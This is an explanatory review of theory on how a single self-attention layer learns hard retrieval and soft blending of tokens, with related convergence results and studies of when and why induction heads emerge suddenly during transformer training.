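Two tokens in a graph can lack an order of priority without sharing a component, although Li and colleagues write that any two must have one or the other. For example, if a is always correct, no path connects b and c in either direction. The theorem still holds because it needs conditions only for tokens joined by arrows, but we can't tell from the graph which token the layer will weight more heavily in a new input that contains b and c without a.

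*Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2025) later used the same graphs but kept only the hard-retrieval part of the theory.

### The growing part and the finite part

The graphs turn into an SVM problem, which Li and colleagues call Graph-SVM. Its solution is the smallest matrix W that meets these conditions for every last token k:

(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ W eₖ = 0 if i and j share a component

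(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ W eₖ ≥ 1 if i has an arrow to j and strict priority over it

The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The left-hand side is the difference between the scores of i and j, so the solution gives tokens in the same component equal scores and separates the scores of strictly ordered tokens by at least 1. Such a matrix always exists if the embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. We can number the components from lowest to highest priority and give each token its component's number as its score.

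In the example where a is correct three times out of four, a and b must have the same score, and c must be at least 1 lower. If the scores are x, x and x − 1, the sum of their squares is 2x² + (x − 1)². This is smallest at x = 1/3, which gives the scores (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). All training inputs end in c, so the other two columns of W are 0.

Graph-SVM ignores how often each token in a component is correct. Li and colleagues account for these frequencies in what they call the cyclic subspace, the set of all changes to W that only shift scores between tokens in the same component. The matrices (eᵢ − eⱼ)eₖᵀ, where i and j share a component in the graph for k, span this subspace. In the example, it has one dimension, along which the score of a rises as that of b falls by the same amount. The Graph-SVM solution gives a and b equal scores, so it is orthogonal to the cyclic subspace.

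To find the finite part of W, we remove every token with lower priority than the correct one from each training input, then minimise the loss on what remains. In the example, this removes c, so the layer only divides the weight between a and b. As with maximum-likelihood estimates, the loss is lowest when the weights match the proportions in the data, so the two scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. The finite part therefore adds 0.55 to the score of a and subtracts 0.55 from the score of b.

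The main theorem covers gradient descent on the log-loss with a constant step size, which the proof requires to be small enough. If there is at least one strict priority, W grows without limit from any starting point, and its direction converges to that of the Graph-SVM solution. The part of W in the cyclic subspace converges to the finite part. Li and colleagues summarise this as

W ≈ C × W_hard + W_soft

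where W_hard is the Graph-SVM solution, W_soft is the finite part and C grows without limit. For the example, the formula gives these attention weights:

| C | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.523 | 0.174 | 0.302 |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.236 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.748 | 0.249 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.00002 |
| limit | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The ratio between a and b is 3 at every value of C, because W_hard adds the same amount to both scores. If a is always correct, W_hard instead gives the scores (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), there is no finite part, and only a keeps any weight in the limit.

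The formula omits two details, neither of which changes the attention weights that the layer approaches on its training inputs. First, the parts of W that never affect a comparison in the training data keep their starting values. Second, the growing part may deviate from W_hard, as long as the deviation becomes small relative to C.

The number of copies in the input still affects the weights. When the trained layer reads "a b b c", W gives each copy of a three times the weight of each copy of b. Since b appears twice, a gets 3/5 of the weight and b gets 2/5. The order of the earlier tokens has no effect, so unlike an induction head, the layer can't look up what followed an earlier c. It is closer to the copying heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves, under some technical assumptions, that training also leads to hard selection in a minimal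 model with a previous-token head and an induction head.

A similar split occurs without attention. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, considered data in which a line can separate some of the points but not all. For example, one class might lie to the left of a vertical axis and the other to the right, with points from both classes mixed on the axis. Training increases the horizontal weight forever, because this always improves the fit to the points on either side. The vertical weight converges to the value that best fits the mixed points. Li and colleagues' theorem has the same form, with strict priorities in place of the separable points and components in place of the mixed ones.

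They also reach the same direction without gradient descent, by finding the matrix with the lowest loss for each limit R on the size of W and then letting R grow. This version allows other decreasing losses, provided that the best finite part is bounded. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* used the same method to study separate query and key matrices, which real transformers have. The direction then minimises the nuclear norm, a different measure of size that favours matrices of lower rank. So we shouldn't expect even a single layer of a real transformer to approach exactly the matrix in Li and colleagues' theorem.

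### What the log-loss contributes

Attention usually makes training non-convex, which means that gradient descent can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Li and colleagues avoid this because the logarithm in the loss fits the exponentials in the softmax. If token j occurs mⱼ times in the input and y is the correct token, the loss on one example is

−ln [m_y exp(s_y) / Σⱼ mⱼ exp(sⱼ)] = ln Σⱼ mⱼ exp(sⱼ) − s_y − ln m_y

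The last two terms are a straight line in the scores. The first is convex, and we can check this by changing the scores in any direction we like, say by an amount uⱼ for each token. The second derivative of the loss along this direction equals the variance of the uⱼ under the current attention weights:

Σⱼ aⱼ uⱼ² − (Σⱼ aⱼ uⱼ)²

where aⱼ is the total weight on token j. A variance can't be negative, so the loss never curves downwards. The scores depend linearly on W, so the loss is convex in W too, and averaging over examples preserves this. With a different loss or output head, training can end in a merely local solution.

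The variance is 0 only if all the tokens in the input have the same uⱼ, in which case the attention weights don't change. Any change to W within the cyclic subspace alters the difference between two tokens in at least one training example, so the loss curves strictly upwards there. There can therefore be at most one best finite part.

The log-loss also prevents the layer from putting almost no weight on a token that is only sometimes correct. If the layer in the example put a weight of one in a million on b and the rest on a, the loss on each example where b is correct would be 13.8. Training with a loss equal to 1 minus the weight on the correct token would instead favour putting all the weight on a, even though b is correct a quarter of the time. That would give an average loss of 1/4, while the blend of 3/4 and 1/4 would give 3/8.

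The same argument shows why scores within a component stay a finite distance apart. An arrow from i to j comes from an example in which i is correct and j is present, so i's score can't fall infinitely far below j's without making the loss infinite. In a component, a path of arrows also leads from j back to i, so j's score can't fall infinitely far below i's either. For tokens with a strict order, only one of these limits applies, so the gap can grow forever.

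### Testing the formula on random data

Li and colleagues checked the theorem on 100 small random problems. For each problem, they drew embeddings for 6 tokens at random from the unit sphere in 8 dimensions. They then generated 6 sequences of 4 tokens and picked each sequence's correct answer at random from its tokens. Ordinary gradient descent slows down as the gradient shrinks, so they used normalised gradient descent, rescaling every step to a length of 0.01.

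They measured how well the directions agreed using the correlation between the whole trained W and W_hard, which is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction. They found the finite part by training another copy of the layer on the reduced inputs, then measured how far the result was from the corresponding part of W.

| Data | Vocabulary | Dimensions | Sequences | Tokens per sequence | Correlation with W_hard | Error in finite part |
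|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | about 0.987 | below 0.01 |
| Answers with a strict order | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 | above 0.99 | no finite part |
| Large vocabulary | 10,000 | 128 | 16 | 64 | about 0.987 | 0.025 |

The first two results were measured after 4,000 steps. In the runs with a strict order, the correct answer was always the token with the highest priority in the sequence, so every component was a single token.

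A correlation slightly below 1 is consistent with the theory, because W also contains the finite part. In the worked example, W follows the formula exactly, yet the correlation is 0.982 at C = 5 and 0.996 at C = 10. The error in the finite part is therefore a useful second measurement, and it was small.

These runs are an easier test of soft composition than they may seem. With 6 sequences and 6 possible last tokens, each graph comes from only one sequence on average, but a component with several tokens needs at least two conflicting examples with the same last token. The run with 10,000 tokens is useful mainly because it has far fewer dimensions than tokens, while the theorem requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. To make this run possible, Li and colleagues read each token's total attention weight directly instead of using an output head. But if they drew the tokens uniformly from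 the whole vocabulary, at least two of the 16 sequences would share a last token in only about 1% of instances, and the correlation would mostly measure hard retrieval.

More data can remove the hard part. When Li and colleagues increased the number of random sequences and kept the other settings fixed, new arrows joined the graph's components until only one remained. W_hard is then 0, and the layer learns only proportions.

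The graph is sensitive to rare exceptions because it records whether a token was ever correct, not how often. If a is correct 999,999 times and b once, the two share a component, and b keeps a weight of one in a million. Under the theorem, this is soft composition, although in practice it would look like hard retrieval.

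## How far does the proof about hard and soft weights reach?

The layer in Li and colleagues' theorem learns one ranking of tokens for each possible last token. The prompt can't change that ranking, but an induction head can follow a pairing that appears only in the prompt. So the two mechanisms retrieve different things, even when both put all their weight on one token. Later papers loosen several of the theorem's other assumptions, but in their proofs only one attention layer is trained.

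### What the assumptions exclude

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The correct next token is in the input | Predicting any token that has not yet appeared |
| The output head returns 1 for a token's own embedding and 0 for all others | Vocabularies with more tokens than the embeddings have dimensions |
| The values are the token embeddings themselves | Heads that attend to one token and promote another |
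| The layer knows no positions except which token is last | Any other use of word order |
| There is one layer and no feed-forward network | Attention that depends on what earlier layers have gathered |

Li and colleagues point out that an example has no influence on the attention parameters if its correct token is missing from the input. For instance, the layer learns nothing when "Obama" follows "Barack" for the first time in a text. The condition on the output head is also far from how models are built in practice, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would require vectors about 17 times as wide as those of the gpt-oss models.

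Huang, Liang and Yang (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction*, replaced the fixed values and output head with a trained matrix that maps each attended token to a different next token. Their example language has four tokens, subject (S), verb (V), object (O) and punctuation (P), and its training sentences are SVOP, VOP, OPP and PSV. The model first learns from the opening pairs that V follows S, O follows V, P follows O and S follows P. Training then changes only the attention parameters. After "S V", the layer learns to attend to V and predicts O, which is not in the input.

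The model can also handle some new inputs. In training, "O P" is followed by P, so O must rank above P when the last token is P. S and V never occur in training inputs that end in P. The limiting solution gives O a score of 1/2, P −1/2, and both S and V 0. On the new input "S P", the layer therefore attends to S and predicts V.

To get this flexibility, Huang and colleagues assume that the training loss can come arbitrarily close to 0, so every input has only one possible continuation. Two tokens can't share a continuation in the first stage, and no token may rank above one token and below another. Their result therefore covers hard retrieval but not soft composition.

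In *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) allow longer chains of priority and study Muon, a recent optimizer that gives every direction in a matrix update the same strength. Under Muon, the parameters approach a matrix that is smallest by a different measure of size from the one in Li and colleagues' theorem. So the choice of optimizer can change the limiting direction, although the matrix still separates the correct tokens from the others.

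### The prompt cannot change the ranking

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* opens with a text about "Granny Susie" that later says "I love Granny". The natural continuation is "Susie". Suppose we add an uncle and swap the names in half of the training examples:

| Prompt | Correct next token | Single trained layer | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granny Susie, Uncle Tom, Granny | Susie | half Susie, half Tom | Susie |
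| Granny Tom, Uncle Susie, Granny | Tom | half Susie, half Tom | Tom |

If we ignore the commas, both prompts contain the same tokens the same number of times and end in "Granny". The difference between the attention scores of the two names is

(e_Susie − e_Tom)ᵀ W e_Granny

This expression doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, so the layer must give both prompts the same prediction. In the token-priority graph for "Granny", each name has an arrow to the other, so they form a component and share the weight. The loss approaches ln 2, about 0.69, and more training can't lower it below that.

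Wu and colleagues use the same property to prove that the layer generalises. Once the layer has learned to score one token above another for a given last token, it keeps that order in every new context that contains both tokens. This is useful if the order is stable across the language, but here the right name depends on the prompt.

A previous-token head removes the obstacle because it lets the induction head match "Granny" with the token before each name. If the embeddings are orthogonal and have the same length, W can be a large multiple of the identity matrix. The weights only need to encode how to compare tokens, because the pairing is in the prompt.

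Swapping the names distinguishes the two mechanisms, because an induction head's weight moves to the other name, while a stored ranking keeps the weight on the same name. A plot of attention weights for a single prompt can't show which mechanism is at work.

### Training can select the wrong tokens

Even within one layer, the theorem depends on the output head. Li and colleagues also trained layers with a more general head, which only has to give each candidate its highest score when the layer outputs that candidate's own embedding. With this head, other tokens' embeddings can also give the candidate a smaller score.

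Suppose that the head's score for the correct token is 1 if the layer attends to that token, 0.6 if it attends to a related token and 0 if it attends to an unrelated one. The current attention weights are 0.001, 0.9 and 0.099, so the output is 0.541. If the embeddings are orthogonal and have the same length, gradient descent changes each attention score in proportion to

(attention weight) × (the head's score for that token − 0.541)

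| Token | Attention weight | Head's score | Push on its attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| related | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.053 |
| unrelated | 0.099 | 0 | −0.054 |

The related token's attention score rises over 100 times as fast as the correct token's, because the correct token starts with so little weight. Whether this lead lasts depends on the embeddings and the other training examples. With the head in the theorem, every wrong token gets 0, so this example could only shift attention towards the correct token.

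Li and colleagues ran one experiment with a squared loss and one with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In both, the trained parameters were closer to a local solution than to the one predicted from the training labels. The layer ended up selecting one token per sequence with the squared loss, but could keep several with cross-entropy. Both experiments used the general head, so they don't show whether the squared loss alone would cause the problem.

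To describe the local solutions, Li and colleagues drew new graphs with arrows from the tokens that the trained layer had selected. The corresponding SVM solution fitted the attention parameters better than the original one. But drawing these graphs requires the trained layer, so the method can explain the direction only after training and can't predict which tokens training will select. They leave a rigorous account of the finite part in these cases to future work.

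### How fast attention becomes hard

The theorem describes the limit of infinite training. With ordinary gradient descent, an unwanted token's score changes more slowly as its weight shrinks, so the weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps.

Normalised gradient descent avoids this slowdown. Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, studied it for a layer that sorts inputs into two classes. They assume that the tokens are nearly orthogonal and that all tokens except the best one in each input are equally good. After enough steps, the best of T tokens has a weight of at least

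1 / (1 + (T − 1) exp(−ct))

Here t is the number of steps and c depends on the step size and the data. With 1,000 tokens, this guarantees a weight of 99% once ct reaches about 11.5. Each further increase of 2.3 in ct makes the remaining weight about ten times smaller.

The direction of the parameters converges much more slowly than the attention weights. The cosine between the trained matrix and the SVM solution differs from 1 by at most a constant times t^(−3/4). Vasudeva and colleagues state the same rate for the distance between the two matrices after scaling both to length 1, but the bound on the cosine implies only t^(−3/8) for that distance, because the squared distance is twice the difference between the cosine and 1. Attention can therefore look completely hard long before the parameters are close to their final direction.

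| Source | Training | Gap from the limiting solution after t steps | Growth of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudeva and colleagues, fixed output vector | normalised steps | t^(−3/4) | t |
| Vasudeva and colleagues, trained output vector | normalised steps that shrink as 1/t | 1/log t | log t |
| Huang and colleagues | normalised steps | (log t)²/t | t |
| Wu and colleagues | Muon, with steps that shrink as 1/√t | (1 + log t)/√t | about √t |

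Wu and colleagues measure the gap by how far the margin falls short of its best value, while the others use the cosine. The slow rate for a trained output vector comes largely from the shrinking steps, which the proof needs because the output vector changes at the same time, so the rate doesn't show that training both parts must be this slow.

All the rates leave out constants, which can be enormous. The bound from Huang and colleagues contains the factor 54NL⁴, where N is the number of distinct training sentences and L is their maximum length. For 1,000 sentences of up to 100 tokens, this factor alone is 5.4 trillion, so the bound guarantees nothing useful until training has run for trillions of steps. But in their experiment with 20 tokens, 900 steps per stage were enough to show convergence. The proofs are therefore more informative about how training slows down or speeds up than about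 how long it takes.

### Growing weights in trained transformers

Researchers had seen weights grow in practice before these proofs. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 saved versions of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The overall size of its parameters grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The cosine between the parameters of consecutive versions also rose quickly towards 1, which they took as a sign that the parameters' direction was converging.

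This evidence is weaker than it looks. In a high-dimensional random walk, the distance from the starting point also grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Each step changes the walk's direction less than the one before, so the cosine between successive points also approaches 1, even though the walk never settles on a direction.

Merrill and colleagues also tested how close trained models were to hard attention. They multiplied all the parameters by 1,000 and compared the model's internal vectors before and after. In the final layers of T5 and XLNet, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9. For RoBERTa it was 0.65, though it was 0.94 one layer earlier. Smaller language models they trained themselves reached 1.00.

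In these small models, most heads either attended to about one position or spread their attention over about 41, the average number available. Both patterns fit averaging hard attention.

But Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't describe uniform growth, which would destroy the unequal blends that the finite part preserves. Suppose a layer has learned to weight two tokens 3 to 1. If all the attention scores grow by a factor of 10, the ratio becomes 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, and the second token gets almost no weight. Only tokens with exactly equal scores keep their relative weights. To test the theorem in a large model, researchers would have to check whether some differences between scores stop growing while others keep growing, which the total size of the parameters can't show.

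### Learning the embeddings

Li and colleagues also keep the embeddings fixed. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* studies how they change in a layer that classifies texts as positive or negative. The first step of gradient descent moves each token's embedding along the output vector in proportion to

α = (occurrences in positive texts − occurrences in negative texts) / (all tokens in the dataset)

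A word that appears 30 times in positive reviews and 10 times in negative ones thus moves towards the positive side. The proof then freezes the embeddings and trains only the query. The query grows without limit and, if its direction converges, comes to select every token that occurs only in texts of one class. It may also select some irrelevant tokens, but not all of them.

For this second stage, each text must contain exactly one such token, and all its other tokens must be equally common in both classes. The theorem's stated condition also requires an impractically large number of dimensions, more than 10⁸⁹ for only 10 texts of 10 tokens. The best evidence that the pattern occurs in practice is an experiment in which two-layer models trained on film and business reviews gave higher attention scores to words more strongly tied to one class.

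### When a frequent token outweighs a better one

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez use token-priority graphs to study changes of topic in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*. A topic is a set of graphs, one for each last token. They train one layer on topic A and another on topics A and B together, then give both an input from topic A. Adding topic B can turn a strict priority between two tokens into a tie but never reverses it. They prove that the mixed layer can change topic only if some lower-priority token occurs more often in the input than every top-priority token.

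This result depends on the size chosen for the parameters. The analysis uses the limiting direction scaled to length 1, and at that scale the softmax is still far from hard.

In the earlier example where a is always correct, scaling the SVM solution to length 1 gives scores of about 0.82 for a and −0.41 for both b and c. One copy of a then has about 3.4 times the weight of one copy of b, so four copies of b together outweigh one copy of a.

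| Size of the parameters | Weight of one a relative to one b | Copies of b needed to outweigh one a |
|---|---|---|
| length 1, one last token | 3.4 | 4 |
| length 1, ten last tokens with graphs like this | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 times the SVM solution | 22,026 | 22,027 |
| limit of training | infinite | never |

With ten last tokens, the total length is shared among ten sets of scores, so the gap between a and b shrinks. How easily b wins depends on how many unrelated last tokens the training data contain. This dependence comes from the scaling, not from anything the layer has learned about a and b. The proved condition still holds for a layer with larger parameters, since a lower-priority token must always outnumber the others to win. But the token needs more copies the longer the layer trains, and in the limit no finite number is enough.

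Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez also tested four models that are now older: GPT-4o, Llama-3.3, Claude-3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model excerpts from one research paper or from two, and compared the continuations. Longer prompts made the two continuations more similar, as their theory predicts. But a longer prompt gives any model more information about what should come next, so this result doesn't show that the single-layer mechanism is responsible.

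### The same split without attention

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) found a similar division in a model with no trained attention. Each context has a fixed vector, and training changes only the final matrix that turns this vector into logits.

One example is "She is excellent at her role as a", which might continue with "doctor" or "lawyer" but not with "run". If "doctor" follows three times as often as "lawyer", the difference between their logits converges to ln 3, while the gap between their logits and that of "run" keeps growing. The parameters again have a finite part, which sets the proportions, and a part that grows in the direction of an SVM solution.

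The split therefore seems to come from combining a softmax, a logarithmic loss and outcomes that never occur in the data. In Li and colleagues' layer, the softmax runs over the tokens in the input, so the same arithmetic leads to hard retrieval and soft composition. Thrampoulidis's result doesn't require the next token to appear in the context. But the simplest condition that guarantees the result requires more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, which is impractical for a large corpus.

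### Why a second layer is difficult

In a deeper transformer, the vector at the last position combines the last token with whatever earlier heads and feed-forward networks have added, so the same attention matrix can rank tokens differently in different prompts. The vectors at earlier positions change too. These changes make induction possible, but they also mean that a graph for each last token no longer determines the scores. The inputs to the second layer also keep changing while the first layer trains.

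*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* avoids this problem by fixing the previous-token head in advance. It also fixes the values and merges the query and key matrices into one. Each token is a vector of random numbers, and the model must find the earlier vector that matches the current one and output the vector that followed it. Training minimises the squared error. Under these conditions, the merged matrix converges in direction to an SVM solution, its size grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and attention becomes hard on the true match.

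The theorem applies only if training brings the loss to 0 and certain terms in the gradient stabilize. The researchers checked these conditions on one representative run. In some other settings, the cosine between the trained matrix and the predicted direction generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95 within the training time. They couldn't tell whether these runs were still converging slowly or had settled on a different direction.

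No one has yet proved that a previous-token head and an induction head, trained together on next-token prediction, split their parameters into a part that keeps growing and a part that stays finite. Li and colleagues also leave open what happens with several heads per layer and with feed-forward networks. Several heads could share the selecting and blending, so that no single head shows the predicted proportions. A feed-forward network could turn a blend back into a single token's vector, and training would then be less likely to make the attention itself hard.

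## When do copying heads appear in training, and why so suddenly?

In the single-layer theorems, attention sharpens gradually for as long as training continues. Language models, by contrast, have no induction heads at first, and then several form within a short stretch, typically in the first few percent of a long training run. Most explanations start from the fact that an induction head and a previous-token head are of little use without each other.

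### The phase change of 2022

Olsson and colleagues described this "phase change" in 2022, after following 34 transformers through training. They repeatedly measured how much extra context helped each model by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this advantage grew to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. At that level, a model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. The final advantage was nearly the same for models of very different sizes.

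The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window, and the training loss, which otherwise levels off smoothly, showed a bump. One-layer models showed neither change. Olsson and colleagues also compared predictions from before and after the change on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Afterwards, the models were better at completing "The Dursleys", which had occurred earlier in the text, but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. An induction head would cause both effects.

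The shifted keys that let one-layer models do induction also made the phase change occur in those models and come earlier in deeper ones. The timing therefore depends on how easily a model can match on the preceding token. But induction heads may not cause the whole improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that the phase change may be when a model learns to use the output of one layer in another, which would make other mechanisms possible too. They also had only 15 saved versions of each large model, so "the same window" is only approximate for those models.

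These results are now mostly of historical interest. Later work still finds that copying heads appear suddenly, but not always in the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, because the timing depends on how the model is trained.

### Broad averaging before sharp selection

On the Markov chains of Edelman and colleagues, two-layer transformers go through three stages. For the sequence A B A C A B A, an idealised model in each stage would predict the next token as follows:

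| Stage | Where the second layer attends | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guesses | makes no difference yet | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Token frequencies | the whole text | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Pair statistics | tokens that followed an earlier A | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The finished models come closer to a smoothed version of the last row. The loss drops quickly at first, barely moves for a long time, and then drops quickly again. During the plateau, the model's predictions are close to the token frequencies, so the head spreads its attention over many tokens before it learns to focus on specific ones.

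The simpler solution that models learn in the middle stage seems to delay the better one. Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that token frequencies carried little or no information, but pairs of tokens remained informative. Models trained on these chains learned much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

They also analysed a stripped-down model with one matrix for the second layer's matching and one number for each distance that the first layer can look back. In the first step of training, the matching matrix moves towards matching identical tokens. The first layer receives no useful signal yet, and its gradient mostly favours the current token. Looking back one place becomes the strongest choice only in the second step, once the matching has begun to work.

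Attention to the tokens three and five places back also gets stronger for a while, but attention to those two and four places back doesn't. Chains with only two tokens, A and B, show why. If a chain usually switches between them, the tokens one and three places after an A are both likely to be B. If it usually repeats the same token, both are likely to be A. Looking back three places therefore gives weaker evidence for the right answer, whereas looking back two places gives the right answer on chains that usually repeat and the wrong one on chains that usually switch. Edelman and colleagues saw the same odd-and-even pattern in real transformers, shortly before the second drop in loss. The stripped-down model explains the plateau less well, since it has little or no plateau itself.

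### Parts that are useless alone

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for the parts whose interaction causes the sudden drop. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on sequences of five items: an image of a handwritten character, its label, a second image, its label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give the label for the last image. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could find the answer only in the context.

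The models first learned to choose one of the two labels present, which is right half the time. Accuracy stayed at that level for a long time, then rose quickly to 99.99%. The researchers repeated the training with parts of the circuit "clamped", meaning they supplied the correct internal values for those parts from the first step, so the model only had to learn the rest. These runs used a single head in the second layer.

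| Supplied from the start | What the model still has to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| the whole first layer | matching and copying in the second layer | a sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| copying | first layer and matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
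| first layer and copying | matching | close to a smooth decline |
| first layer and matching | copying | smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts must come together: a first layer that passes each token's identity one place forward, a query and key that match in the second layer, and an OV circuit that turns the attended label into an output. Earlier researchers had focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

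A small calculation shows why parts that each improve smoothly can produce a sudden change together. Let three numbers a, b and c stand for the strength of the parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². The gradient moves a at the speed

(1 − abc) × bc

If b and c are both 0.1, a hardly moves, because improving the first layer does little to reduce the loss until matching and copying work. If all three start at 0.1, they take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, and the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. They reach 0.9 after another 1.4 units, and the loss falls to 0.04. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, a rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units, and the loss falls smoothly from the start.

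The split between matching and copying also explains some delays. Adding more kinds of characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels slowed only copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could therefore delay induction heads in language models, though they tested only this small task.

Extra heads made learning faster. Each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task with the other seven switched off throughout training, but the loss dropped later than in the full model.

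### Two competing attention patterns

Singh and colleagues' explanation needs several parts. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, argue that softmax attention can produce a jump even when there is only one part to learn. They consider just the first step of the induction circuit, in which a head copies the previous token. Their model is a single attention layer with one head. It reads L random tokens and has to output, at every position, the token one place earlier. (The first position has to output the last token.)

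By symmetry, they describe the attention pattern with two numbers, which physicists call order parameters. One is the strength of uniform attention, and the other is the strength of copy attention. In a softmax layer the weights sum to 1, so if a share w of the attention goes to copying, the remaining 1 − w is spread evenly:

weight on the previous token: w + (1 − w) / L

weight on every other token: (1 − w) / L

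At w = 0 the head averages the whole text, and at w = 1 it performs hard retrieval.

The theory is Bayesian. It identifies the most probable attention pattern given a number of training examples and a prior, a preference that exists before any data, rather than following training step by step. The prior favours small parameters and therefore even attention, since all scores are equal if the parameters are 0. The most probable pattern has the lowest sum of two penalties, one for poor fit to the data and one for large parameters. With more examples, the fit to the data counts for more.

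With invented numbers, the penalty under the prior is 0 for uniform attention, 30 for copying, and 20 for an even blend of the two. Uniform attention adds a penalty of 0.1 for each example it fits badly, and the blend adds 0.05 per example. Copying adds none because it fits every example.

| Training examples | Uniform | Blend | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 300 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
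| 400 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

The pattern with the lowest total penalty changes from uniform to copy at 300 examples, and the blend never has the lowest. If the blend's penalty under the prior were only 10, it would have the lowest total between 200 and 400 examples, and the change would be gradual.

In the real calculation, softmax attention resembles the table. There are two minima with a hump between them, and at a critical amount of data the lowest point jumps from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order transition, as when water boils. In Lavie and colleagues' experiments, the loss dropped abruptly near 300 training examples, as the theory predicted.

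Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, has no such jump. Its weights don't have to sum to 1, so the two order parameters can vary separately, and both start near 0. Uniform attention appears first and grows continuously. By 100 examples, the head attended evenly to the whole text. Copying then gradually replaced uniform attention as the number of examples rose into the hundreds.

For long sequences, the number of examples that softmax attention needs grows roughly as L (ln L)², where L is the sequence length, so going from 25 to 50 tokens about triples it.

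The theory doesn't cover the second layer, where the induction head forms, and it assumes random tokens and a training target that explicitly requires the previous token. Its jump also appears across models, since Lavie and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of data and examined its final state, whereas Olsson and colleagues' plots show a jump during a single training run. The amount of data seen also grows during a single run, but a half-trained model need not be in its most probable state.

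They conclude that monitoring would find no observable signal before the softmax jump. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found a partial warning in Pythia 1B, a public model with a billion parameters. Xu measured roughly how many independent directions a head's output varies in. For the head that became the strongest induction head, this number rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. At that point, the head still gave the correct token less attention than an average token. By 6.3 billion tokens, it gave the correct token 172 times as much attention as an average token. But the measure also rises in heads that go on to do other things, so it can be used to detect that a head is specialising, but not what it is specialising in.

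### A formula for the moment of emergence

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, worked out how the timing depends on the training set-up. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on ordinary web text and added six Pythia models with up to 7 billion. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the point of emergence. Their formula for the number of training tokens up to that point is

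tokens until emergence = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the batch size (the number of texts processed before each update of the parameters) and C is the context length in tokens. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.74 and 13.9. Their product is about 46 million tokens. Each update uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so induction heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates.

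Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations three times each, which allows a comparison:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted (million tokens) | Observed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 27 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 60 | 94 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 170 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 407 | 426 |

The formula is roughly accurate, with errors of up to about a third. When the batch size doubles, copying heads appear after 55% more tokens but 23% fewer updates. When the context length doubles, they appear after 30% more tokens and 35% fewer updates. The model therefore learns more from each update when the update uses more tokens, but the gain is less than proportional.

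Across all 35 models, the correlation between predicted and observed tokens was 0.986. This slightly overstates the fit, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, which the formula also uses. For models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of updates.

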